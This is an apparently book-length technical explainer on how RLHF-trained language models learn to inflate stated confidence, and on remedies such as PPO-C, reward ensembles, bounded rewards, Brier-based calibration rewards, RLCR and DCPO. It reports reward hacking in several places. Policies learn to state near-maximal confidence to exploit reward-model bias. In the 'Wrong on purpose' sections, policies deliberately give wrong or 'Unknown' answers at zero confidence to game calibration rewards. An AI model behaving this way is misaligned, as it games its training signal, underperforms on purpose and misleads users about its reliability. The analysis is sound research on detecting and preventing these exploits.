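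## Limiting the exploit inside PPO

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and change how PPO uses its scores. Leng and colleagues do this with their second method, PPO-C (PPO with calibrated reward calculation), which doesn't require retraining the reward model or having an answer key. More general limits on reward hacking, such as a larger KL coefficient or an ensemble of reward models, also apply during PPO training, though researchers developed them to address other exploits.

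### How PPO-C works

PPO-C trains on the same prompts as PPO†, so a quarter of the single-turn prompts ask for a confidence score. When the policy responds to one of these, a program removes the confidence score and sends the rest of the response to the reward model, which returns a reward $\hat r$. The reward model never receives the confidence score, so its confidence bias cannot affect $\hat r$.

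The program also keeps a running average $m$ of these scores. If $\bar r_t$ is the mean score in batch $t$, then

$$m_t = \alpha\,\bar r_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

The stated confidence, rescaled to a number $s$ between 0 and 1, comes back in at the last step:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - m)(s - 0.5), \qquad w = 2$$

Suppose the running average is 0.8, and the reward model gives "Astana" 1.2 and "Almaty" 0.4.

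| Answer | Score without confidence | Reward at $s=0$ | At $s=0.5$ | At $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astana | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Almaty | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

High confidence now raises the reward for the better answer and lowers it for the worse one. If the policy does not state its confidence, the program sets $s$ to 0.5, which leaves the score unchanged. Prompts that do not ask for confidence keep their ordinary reward.

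### What the rule rewards

With $w = 2$ the formula simplifies to

$$r = m + 2s\,(\hat r - m)$$

The expected reward is a straight line in $s$, so the best confidence is always at one end of the scale. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of scoring 1.2 and a 30% chance of scoring 0.4. Its expected score is 0.96 and expected reward is $0.8 + 0.32s$. A stated confidence of 10 gets 1.12 on average, while an honest 7 gets 1.02. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, the honest 7 would get the higher expected reward.

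The formula also changes the incentive to answer well. Each extra point of quality adds $1 + w(s-0.5)$ to the reward. With $w = 2$, the reward at $s = 0$ is exactly $m$ regardless of answer quality, while at $s = 1$ it is $2\hat r - m$, so each extra point of quality counts twice. Above $w = 2$, the added reward would be negative at low confidence, and a policy that stated a confidence of 0 would earn more for worse answers.

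A policy that always picked the better end of the scale would earn $m + 2\max(\hat r - m, 0)$, which favours risky answers. Suppose $m = 0.8$. A safe answer that scores 0.8 earns 0.8. A risky answer that is equally likely to score 1.2 or 0.4 has the same expected score but earns 1.2 on average, provided the policy can tell whether it has written the high-scoring or the low-scoring version before it states its confidence.

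A more practical problem is that $m$ averages over different prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss compares responses to the same prompt, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a separate constant to each prompt's scores leaves the loss unchanged. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that some prompts get higher scores regardless of response quality. Suppose the average is 0.8. If "Astana" scores 0.7 and "Almaty" 0.3, PPO-C rewards low confidence in both answers, but on another prompt where the responses score 1.5 and 1.1, it rewards high confidence in both. This would be partly useful if hard questions had lower scores, but the loss doesn't ensure that they do.

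Comparing answers to the same prompt would be fairer. Fu and colleagues subtract the score of the reference policy's response to the same prompt, and found that one such response works about as well as ten. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the reward model's loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero. Leng and colleagues tried neither method with PPO-C. Even with a better threshold, PPO-C would train confidence to predict the reward model's score, which can be high for a wrong answer such as "Almaty".

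### What PPO-C did to the policies

The table gives averages over the six test datasets for prompts that ask for a direct answer, calculated from the paper's results. The last column is an upper limit on mean stated confidence.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | PPO | 0.541 | 0.411 | 0.952 |
| | PPO† | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.997 |
| | PPO-M | 0.544 | 0.375 | 0.919 |
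| | PPO-C | 0.536 | 0.334 | 0.869 |
| Mistral-7B | PPO | 0.557 | 0.401 | 0.958 |
| | PPO† | 0.554 | 0.411 | 0.965 |
| | PPO-M | 0.557 | 0.327 | 0.885 |
| | PPO-C | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.905 |

PPO-C had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in all twelve comparisons. It did better than PPO-M, the version with a retrained reward model, on Llama3-8B and worse on Mistral-7B.

Its strongest result is on CommonsenseQA with Llama3-8B, where ECE fell from 0.1729 under ordinary PPO to 0.0457. Accuracy rose by only 0.006, so nearly all of the improvement came from lower stated confidence. The policy's average confidence came close to its accuracy, but AUROC hardly moved (0.5815 to 0.5835), so its confidence scores were barely better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

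The other datasets are similar. AUROC rose in seven of the twelve comparisons with ordinary PPO and fell in five. The Llama3-8B average was 0.542, about the same as under ordinary PPO (0.545) and better than under PPO† (0.506). On TruthfulQA, AUROC fell from 0.544 to 0.486, which is no better than chance. Mean confidence also didn't track accuracy across datasets. The PPO-C policy's mean confidence was at most 0.91 on GSM8K, where it was right 10% of the time, and at most 0.82 on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 77% of the time.

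General ability changed little. Llama3-8B scored 7.87 on MT-Bench and 13.7 on Arena-Hard, slightly below its scores with ordinary PPO (8.00 and 14.6). Mistral-7B scored 7.92 and 11.4, slightly above its scores with ordinary PPO (7.84 and 10.5).

Leng and colleagues also varied $w$ on Llama3-8B, again with direct answers.

| $w$ | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
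| 0.5 | 0.539 | 0.410 | 0.949 | 0.542 | 8.03 | 14.7 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.370 | 0.906 | 0.532 | 7.91 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.334 | 0.869 | 0.542 | 7.87 | 13.7 |

As $w$ increased, confidence fell steadily and benchmark scores fell slightly. This is decent evidence that the adjustment itself reduces overconfidence. AUROC had no trend, so there is no sign that the adjustment makes confidence more informative.

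The running average is essential. With $\alpha = 0$, the threshold stays at its initial value, the reward model's mean score on its own evaluation data. On CommonsenseQA, this gave an ECE of 0.2251 and an AUROC of 0.511, almost identical to PPO† (0.2222 and 0.511). On GSM8K, accuracy and ECE added up to 1.000 and AUROC was 0.5, which is what full confidence in every answer would produce. So the exploit can return even though the reward model's input never includes the stated confidence. The formula may explain this. If the policy's answers score 0.5 above the frozen threshold on average, raising the stated confidence from 0 to 10 adds 1.0 to the average reward, or 0.1 per point, the same bonus as in the earlier example of a biased reward model.

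A running average rises with the scores and removes most of this bonus, but it lags. If the mean score rises by $\delta$ per batch, the average settles $9\delta$ below it, so PPO-C still slightly favours high confidence while the policy is improving quickly. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the lag, but calibration got worse, with an ECE of 0.866 on GSM8K and 0.082 on CommonsenseQA. The paper gives no error bars, so the worse calibration may be variation between runs.

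A variant uses the running average only to decide the direction of the adjustment. It adds $w|\hat r|(s-0.5)$ to scores above the average and subtracts it from scores below. Its ECE was a little lower at $w = 0.5$ (0.390 against 0.410) and the same at $w = 1$. However, the size of the adjustment depends on $|\hat r|$, and the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary.

Combining PPO-C with PPO-M's retrained reward model was worse than using either alone, with an average ECE of 0.436 and an accuracy of 0.510. PPO-C removes the confidence score before the reward model evaluates the response, so the retraining on confidence can't take effect. This explains why the combination didn't help, but not why it made the results worse.

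### Why confidence did not go to the extremes

A policy that maximized the reward formula would state a confidence of 0 for about half of its answers and 10 for the rest. The trained policies instead stayed in the upper part of the scale, which is probably why PPO-C is better calibrated than its reward formula would suggest.

The starting distribution is the most likely cause because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the policy learns only from the confidence values it samples. A policy that writes numbers from 6 to 10 can move towards 6 after a poor answer, but it has almost no chance to learn that a 0 would earn more. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a related limit in methods such as Leng and colleagues'. Because the policy samples its confidence as a numeral, its only calibration signal is a single reward for the number it wrote.

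The policy may also be unable to predict whether its answer will beat the average. If so, the rewards for raising confidence after good answers and lowering it after bad ones roughly cancel. PPO-C would then remove the bonus for confidence without teaching the policy much about when to be confident, which fits the low AUROC.

Neither account explains why confidence ended below its starting level. On Llama3-8B, the upper limit fell from 0.941 in the fine-tuned model to 0.869. The reward model may score the shortened response against a prompt that still asks for a confidence score, and lower the reward because the confidence score is missing. If the running average also includes ordinary prompts, most responses to the confidence prompts would score below it, and PPO-C would favour low confidence overall. This is speculation, but a developer could check it by logging the mean of $\hat r - m$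 for the confidence prompts alone.

### A larger KL coefficient

Raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ reduces some kinds of reward hacking. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and increased $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. The reward model's scores fell, but the policy won more comparisons against its starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. Eisenstein and colleagues caution that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that where the reward is reliable, developers want the policy to move away from its starting point.

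The penalty is poorly suited to limiting inflated confidence because changing one digit adds so little KL. In the earlier example with confidence spread evenly from 6 to 10, the same tenfold increase still left the ideal policy's mean confidence at 9.45, and keeping it near 8 took a $\beta$ of about 1. But at that strength, when a right answer scores one point above a wrong one, its probability relative to the wrong one rises only by a factor of 2.7, so the answers would also improve much less.

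PPO applies the KL penalty to each token, so a developer could raise $\beta$ for the confidence tokens alone. With $\beta$ set to 1 for those tokens and 0.01 for the rest, the formula gives a mean confidence of 8.2 and leaves the answers free to change. This result is derived and still needs to be confirmed by a training run. The higher penalty would preserve any overconfidence in the reference policy, and it would not prevent a rise in stated confidence that began with more assertive wording earlier in the response.

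The nearest evidence on stated confidence, the weaker inflation in Leng and colleagues' Mistral-7B runs, does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Early stopping

When training stops can matter more than which method is used. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary PPO ended one pass over the data with a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% on AlpacaEval, where the starting model's rate is 50% by definition. The best checkpoint from the same run reached 70.5%, and the best checkpoints of the other methods they tried did about as well.

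They also found that several methods began to fail at about the same reward, roughly 6.0 for that reward model, so reaching it can serve as a warning sign. At that point, the reward model gave the policy's response about an 80% chance of being preferred to the reference policy's, and the win rate fell once the chance rose above that.

A reward threshold is unlikely to work for stated confidence because the inflation can start at any reward level and may add only a few tenths of a point. A better rule is to keep the last checkpoint before AUROC falls or mean confidence diverges from accuracy on the held-out questions described earlier. This helps only if the answers improve before the confidence inflates. PPO can quickly learn to state a confidence of 10, so the useful period may be short. Leng and colleagues' tables don't show how long it lasts because they cover only finished policies.

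### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, in the hope that their errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on summarisation and dialogue. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data. That gave 25 reward models for each task and size. They combined the scores from five models at a time, using the mean, median, minimum, or mean minus the standard deviation.

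Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. On one summarisation task, best-of-64 selections by the largest single reward models beat the starting model 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs reached 90%.

But ensembles did not prevent exploits that worked on every member. In the dialogue task, the share of responses formatted as lists rose to about 50% under PPO, compared with roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the training data. Summaries on one task doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction when far from their training data, so their scores are similar and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty is low.

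*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same weakness in a setting where language models judge the policy's solutions to mathematics problems. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but with long training the ensemble's reward kept rising while true accuracy on GSM8K fell. The same thing happened with a single judge.

Confidence bias looks like another shared error, since Leng and colleagues found it in every reward model they tested. If five ensemble members agree about an answer and add 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 to its reward per point of confidence, their mean bonus is 0.10. Subtracting the standard deviation to penalise disagreement still leaves 0.072. An ensemble would help more if it included reward models without the bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B often preferred hedged wrong answers on PlausibleQA, which suggests that partial exceptions exist. Neither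 ensemble study measured stated confidence.

### Bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues' own remedy is to limit how much reward any response can earn. Their method, preference as reward (PAR), compares the response's score $r$ with the scores of $M$ responses from the reference policy to the same prompt:

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{k}\big)$$

Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that the response beats one of the reference responses, so the total cannot exceed 1. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval after one pass of PPO on Gemma2-2B.

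| Reward used in PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on strong reference responses | 47.6% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping around a running mean failed completely, perhaps because the limits rise along with the reward. PAR also kept working through a second pass, when rescaling began to fail. However, PAR does not fully solve the problem. In a GRPO run on Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the unchanged score, and with PAR it still ended near 0.62. On Qwen3-4B-Base, PAR finished slightly behind the unchanged score.

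These experiments did not directly test stated confidence, and Fu and colleagues removed every example whose responses contained the word "confidence" from their main dataset. PAR's formula implies that it would still score a stated confidence of 10 above a 6 whenever the reward model does, because a sigmoid preserves order, but the size of the gap would change.

This example uses the same reference policy and bonus as before, with $\beta = 0.01$. If an answer with a stated confidence of 6 scores the same as the reference response, changing the 6 to a 10 raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.60, and the ideal policy still writes a 10 about 91% of the time. If the answer scores three points above the reference response, the same change raises the reward only from 0.953 to 0.968, and mean confidence is 8.7 instead of 10. For an answer three points below, mean confidence is 9.0. PAR would therefore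 weaken the exploit on very good and very bad answers and leave it almost intact on ordinary ones.

Under GRPO, even a small gap can have a large effect because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards magnifies it. *EmoCaliber* (2025), which trains a model to identify emotions in images and state its confidence, reports this effect with a bounded reward based on known labels, where stated confidence concentrated above 0.9. Removing the division and switching to a log-likelihood reward together largely fixed the overconfidence, but their separate effects are unclear.

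### Scoring only the answer

The simplest remedy is to remove the stated confidence from the response before the reward model scores it, and to use that score unadjusted. This is PPO-C with $w = 0$. A given answer then earns the same reward whatever confidence follows it, so the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's confidence distribution for that answer. This removes the bonus for high confidence, which a larger KL coefficient, an ensemble or a bounded reward would only shrink.

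Leng and colleagues did not test $w = 0$, but their run at $w = 0.5$ comes close. Its ECE, AUROC and upper limit on confidence were all better than those of PPO†, which used the same prompts. All three were almost the same as under ordinary PPO, where no training prompt asked for confidence. Removing the stated confidence before scoring therefore seems to undo most of the damage, and a larger $w$ lowers confidence further.

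The developer should also remove the request for a confidence score from the prompt shown to the reward model, so that the response is not penalized for lacking one. A separate format check should reward the policy for including the confidence score, since otherwise nothing discourages the policy from leaving it out. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" remain in the text that the reward model scores, so PPO can still train the policy to drop them.

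The larger drawback is that the method doesn't train stated confidence. The policy gets no extra reward for writing a confidence of 3 after "Almaty". At best, the method preserves the calibration of the starting model, and Llama3-8B was already badly overconfident before PPO began. Even that is not guaranteed, because the results for correctness-only rewards in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* suggest that confidence can drift as a side effect of other changes.

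## Rewarding confidence against known answers

A developer who has the correct answers can train stated confidence directly by rewarding each confidence score according to whether the model's answer was correct.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Write $c$ for the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score with its sign reversed, $-(c-z)^2$, can serve as a reward for confidence. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

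$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on $c$, and $(c-p)^2$ is zero at $c = p$ and positive everywhere else. The policy's expected penalty is therefore lowest when it states its true chance of being right, as a proper scoring rule requires.

The error needs to be squared. With the absolute error $|c-z|$, the expected penalty is $p + (1-2p)c$, which is linear in $c$, so for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is lowest at a confidence of 1. PPO-C's linear rule has the same flaw.

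The Brier penalty is also mild near the truth. At $p = 0.7$, stating 0.8 costs 0.01 on average and stating 1 costs 0.09.

### Correctness plus a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier term to the usual reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Answering "Astana" with a confidence of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.99. Answering "Almaty" earns −0.81 with a confidence of 0.9 but only −0.04 with 0.2, so the reward now favors stating low confidence in the wrong answer.

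The two terms do not conflict, at least for a policy that maximises the reward. For any answer, the best confidence is $p$, by the proof above. With that confidence the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues' guarantee covers only this result, not whether training will find such a policy.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not been through RLHF, using GRPO with no KL penalty. The policy wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its doubts and then a confidence score. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They deleted one or both of the useful paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the policy would often have good reason to be unsure.

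| Version | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

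RLCR reduced ECE to 0.03 on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy (the 0.9-point difference is within the noise on 1,000 questions). The rise in AUROC matters more, because a low ECE alone does not make confidence informative. The RLCR policy used most of the confidence scale, while the policy trained only on correctness put nearly all its answers between 0.9 and 1. The separate classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, but it requires running a second 7B model alongside the first.

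The comparison is a little unfair to the correctness-only policy, which was not trained to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues got a confidence from it by appending a sentence to its finished answer. To check how much the written analysis contributed, they asked this policy for one too, and its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR policy still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis. Most of the gain therefore comes from training with the calibration reward.

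Results on other models were weaker. RLCR lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and from 0.36 to 0.23 on Qwen3-8B, but AUROC reached only 0.58 on both. On mathematics problems, the Qwen2.5 policy's AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the separate classifier. Briefly fine-tuning the policy on written analyses before RLCR closed that gap, but the policy then often put stray numbers in the answer field on non-mathematical questions.

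Calibration on unfamiliar questions also remained mediocre. ECE fell by half, to 0.21, but a user who trusts the model's stated confidence will still be misled fairly often.

### Wrong on purpose

A policy can also hack a reward for calibration, but with low stated confidence instead of high. It gets a perfect Brier score by giving a clearly wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. For example, it might answer the Kazakhstan question with "Paris. Confidence: 0".

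Whether this pays depends on the weight of the Brier term. With a weight of $k$, the reward is $z - k(c-z)^2$, and an honest attempt earns on average

$$p - kp(1-p)$$

A deliberate wrong answer earns 0. With $k = 2$ and $p = 0.3$, an honest attempt earns $0.3 - 2 \times 0.21 = -0.12$, so the policy does better by not trying. The break-even point is $p = 1 - 1/k$, which is 0.5 for $k = 2$ and 0.75 for $k = 4$. At $k = 1$ there is no break-even point above 0, because every honest attempt with some chance of success earns more than 0.

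The logarithmic score, $\log c$ for a right answer and $\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one, is another proper scoring rule. Its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1, which makes attempting an answer even less attractive. The table compares expected rewards for honest attempts, including one point for a right answer.

| Chance of being right | Brier, $k=1$ | Brier, $k=2$ | Log score | Wrong on purpose |
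|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues built a toy task to test whether a policy would learn this exploit. The policy saw up to five draws from five possible outcomes with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right, with a confidence of 0. When trained with the log score, it soon answered −1 nearly every time, and accuracy fell to 0. When trained with the Brier version, it reached 34.4% accuracy with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

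The failed policy had a perfect ECE and Brier score, both 0.00. Of the usual measures, only accuracy exposes this exploit.

The exploit was easy to find in the toy task because the prompt described it. When Damani and colleagues used the log score on HotpotQA, they saw no sign of hacking, and accuracy was 59.5%, slightly lower than with the Brier version. But when they dropped the correctness term and continued training a policy already trained for accuracy on the Brier term alone, it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

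### Three conditions for a safe reward

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* gives a general test for this weakness. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. A safe pair meets three conditions:

- **Interpretability.** $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls.
- **Proper scoring.** For an answer with chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $c = p$.
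- **Best effort.** The expected reward of an honest policy, $E(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, rises with $p$.

Best effort is the condition that rules out deliberate mistakes, and it reduces to a check at a single point. Differentiating gives

$$E'(p) = f(p) - g(p) + \big[p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p)\big]$$

Under a proper scoring rule, the expected reward peaks at $c = p$, so the bracket is zero and the slope is $f(p) - g(p)$. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, this difference is smallest at zero confidence. The reward is therefore safe if a right answer stated with zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. For the Brier reward with weight $k$, $f(0) = 1-k$ and $g(0) = 0$, so the reward is safe up to $k = 1$, the weight RLCR uses. The log score fails for any weight because $f$ drops to minus infinity as $c$ approaches zero.

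A developer can still use the log score safely by forbidding confidence values very close to 0 and giving the score a small enough weight. For example, with a weight of $1/\log 202$, the reward is safe for confidence above 1/203.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with a variant of GRPO. The table gives accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, split by difficulty, and on the easier problems in DeepMath-103K, a mathematics dataset.

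| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier, $k=2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier, $k=1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Brier–log hybrid (meets all three conditions) | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

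The losses at $k = 2$ look like the predicted exploit. The policy lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, where the chance of being right is usually below the break-even point of 0.5. By the end of some runs, the policy was replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On ordinary HotpotQA, where the policy is right about 65% of the time, the same reward did almost no harm.

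The theory does not predict two of the results. On the hard questions in BigMath, another mathematics dataset, accuracy at $k = 2$ was 31.9%, close to the 32.3% with the correctness reward, even though most of these questions should fall below the break-even point. BigMath's other questions are much easier, so the policy may rarely have had the chance to learn that giving up earns more reward. The hybrid reward had the opposite problem, because it met all three conditions, yet accuracy on DeepMath fell by 20 points. The conditions describe which policy earns the most reward, but a reward that meets them can still be hard to learn from.

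Answering "Unknown" may also not always be an exploit. The paper counts an abstention as a wrong answer, which is fair if the user wants a best guess clearly marked as a guess. But a doctor looking up a dose might well prefer "Unknown" to an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

### Training with PPO for different users

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents the difference between users with a threshold $t$. Each user sets $t$ and wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least $t$. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer scores $-3$, so answering has the same expected reward as saying "I don't know" when the policy has a 75% chance of being right.

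Their first attempt, which put a random threshold in each training prompt, worked badly. The policy refused about equally often at every threshold, and it refused too often even at $t = 0$, where guessing carries no penalty.

They then had the policy state a confidence $c$ and left the decision to a simple rule, which withholds the answer if $c < t$. To get a single reward, they rescaled the payoffs to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t - 1$ for withholding, and averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

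$$R = 2z\int_0^c dt + 2\int_c^1 t\,dt - 1 = 2cz - c^2 = z - (c-z)^2$$

This is the same reward as RLCR's, derived differently. The derivation also gives the Brier term a practical meaning, as part of the average payoff over users whose tolerance for error is uniformly distributed.

For this version, Wu and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems, so their results are some of the most relevant evidence on whether PPO can teach calibration when the reward is sound. They tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They measured calibration error with a smoothed form of ECE, which doesn't require choosing how to group the predictions.

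| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| PPO, correctness only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| PPO, correctness and Brier | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| PPO, correctness only, confidence from the value network | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

With only 100 problems, the differences in accuracy among the three PPO versions mean little, but the gain in calibration is too large to dismiss, and AUROC rose by 0.12 over ordinary PPO. PPO-M and PPO-C, which did not use known answers, lowered stated confidence but barely changed AUROC. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that PPO itself does not prevent confidence from becoming informative.

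The value network does surprisingly well for a method that requires no extra training. When the reward is correctness, its prediction at the last token already estimates the chance that the answer is right. In ordinary RLHF, which has no answer key, the same network predicts the reward model's score, so its prediction no longer directly estimates that chance.

Wu and colleagues also tested the mathematics-trained policies on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The policy trained with the Brier term was right only 5.8% of the time. Some of the skill still carried over, as AUROC rose from 0.561 before any training to 0.704 and calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459. That error is close to Gemini-2.5-Pro's 0.451 on the same test, but it is still very large for a policy that is nearly always wrong. The value network transferred less well, with an error of 0.665.

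### Long answers

A single confidence score is of limited use for an answer several paragraphs long. Wu and colleagues trained a version that gives a confidence score for each step of a solution. Because the answer key covers only the final result, they combined the step scores into one number and applied the same reward to it.

The way the policy combines its step scores affects how well they distinguish sound steps from faulty ones. If it multiplies them, ten steps at 0.8 give 0.11, so a wrong solution can get a sensible overall score while every step still looks fairly safe. If it takes the lowest score instead, at least one step must score 0.11 to give the same result. With GPT-5 judging the steps, the minimum had an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.741 for the product and 0.617 for the untrained model.

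Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, check every sentence. Their policies write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a factual article, and a fact-checking model compares the sentence with web pages about the subject and returns its own score, which is rescaled to a number $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is based on the average over sentences of

$$q\log c + (1-q)\log(1-c)$$

which is highest when $c = q$. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It with GRPO, using a copy of the policy as the fact-checker to save money.

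They also trained versions with DPO on pairs of articles that were identical except for their scores. The preferred copy had the fact-checker's scores, and the rejected copy had different scores chosen at random. Leng and colleagues' calibrated DPO uses similar matched pairs, but here the preference is based on evidence rather than a labeller's taste.

For testing, each Llama policy scored the sentences of fixed articles. The correlation is between stated confidence and factual accuracy, as rated by GPT-4o.

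| Version | Biographies: calibration error | Rank correlation | PopQA: calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 0.01 | 23.7% | 0.05 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.8% | 0.56 | 25.9% | 0.53 |
| GRPO | 4.2% | 0.65 | 6.2% | 0.63 |
| DPO | 7.3% | 0.66 | 1.7% | 0.63 |

Both test sets were outside the training data. Supervised fine-tuning taught the policy to rank sentences, but its confidence numbers were still far from accurate. The two methods that used preferences or rewards corrected most of this error. DPO trained on the policy's own fact-checks did only slightly worse than DPO trained on GPT-4o's, which suggests that the evidence used for fact-checking matters more than the size of the model doing it.

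The log score here has no large bonus for being right, so in principle the policy could write false sentences with a confidence of 0. It could also fill the article with truisms and give each one a 10. Zhang and colleagues added a reward for informative content and found that the articles kept their length and accuracy. But they trained for only one pass over the data after the initial fine-tuning, so longer runs might show more of these problems.

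### Separating the answer from its confidence

Under GRPO, RLCR's calibration term also acts on the reasoning tokens, and Ma and colleagues argue that this reduces accuracy. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), rewards the answer and the confidence separately. This also removes the incentive for deliberate mistakes, because the answer tokens no longer receive any reward when the answer is wrong.

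They trained Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on correctness, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO on correctness, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR is about four points below the best GRPO figure. But GRPO also loses three points when the policy has to state its confidence, so the Brier term may account for only a small part of the gap. The loss was much larger on the 2024 AIME, from 40.0% to 32.8%, though that set has only 30 problems. Ma and colleagues' ablation is better evidence for separating the two rewards. When they merged the rewards again and left the rest of DCPO unchanged, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258.

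Ma and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing. They prove that, for an overconfident policy that is more confident when right, the gradient for accuracy points partly against the gradient for calibration. Training for accuracy favours right answers, which carry higher confidence, so it raises confidence that was already too high. However, the proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, even though raising accuracy also narrows the gap between an overconfident policy's confidence and its accuracy. If the calibration loss is the square of this gap and the calculation includes the change in accuracy, the conflict disappears, because the covariance between correctness and confidence cannot exceed the variance of correctness. Noise in the shared reward seems a more likely cause, and Ma and colleagues saw larger swings in the gradients under RLCR.

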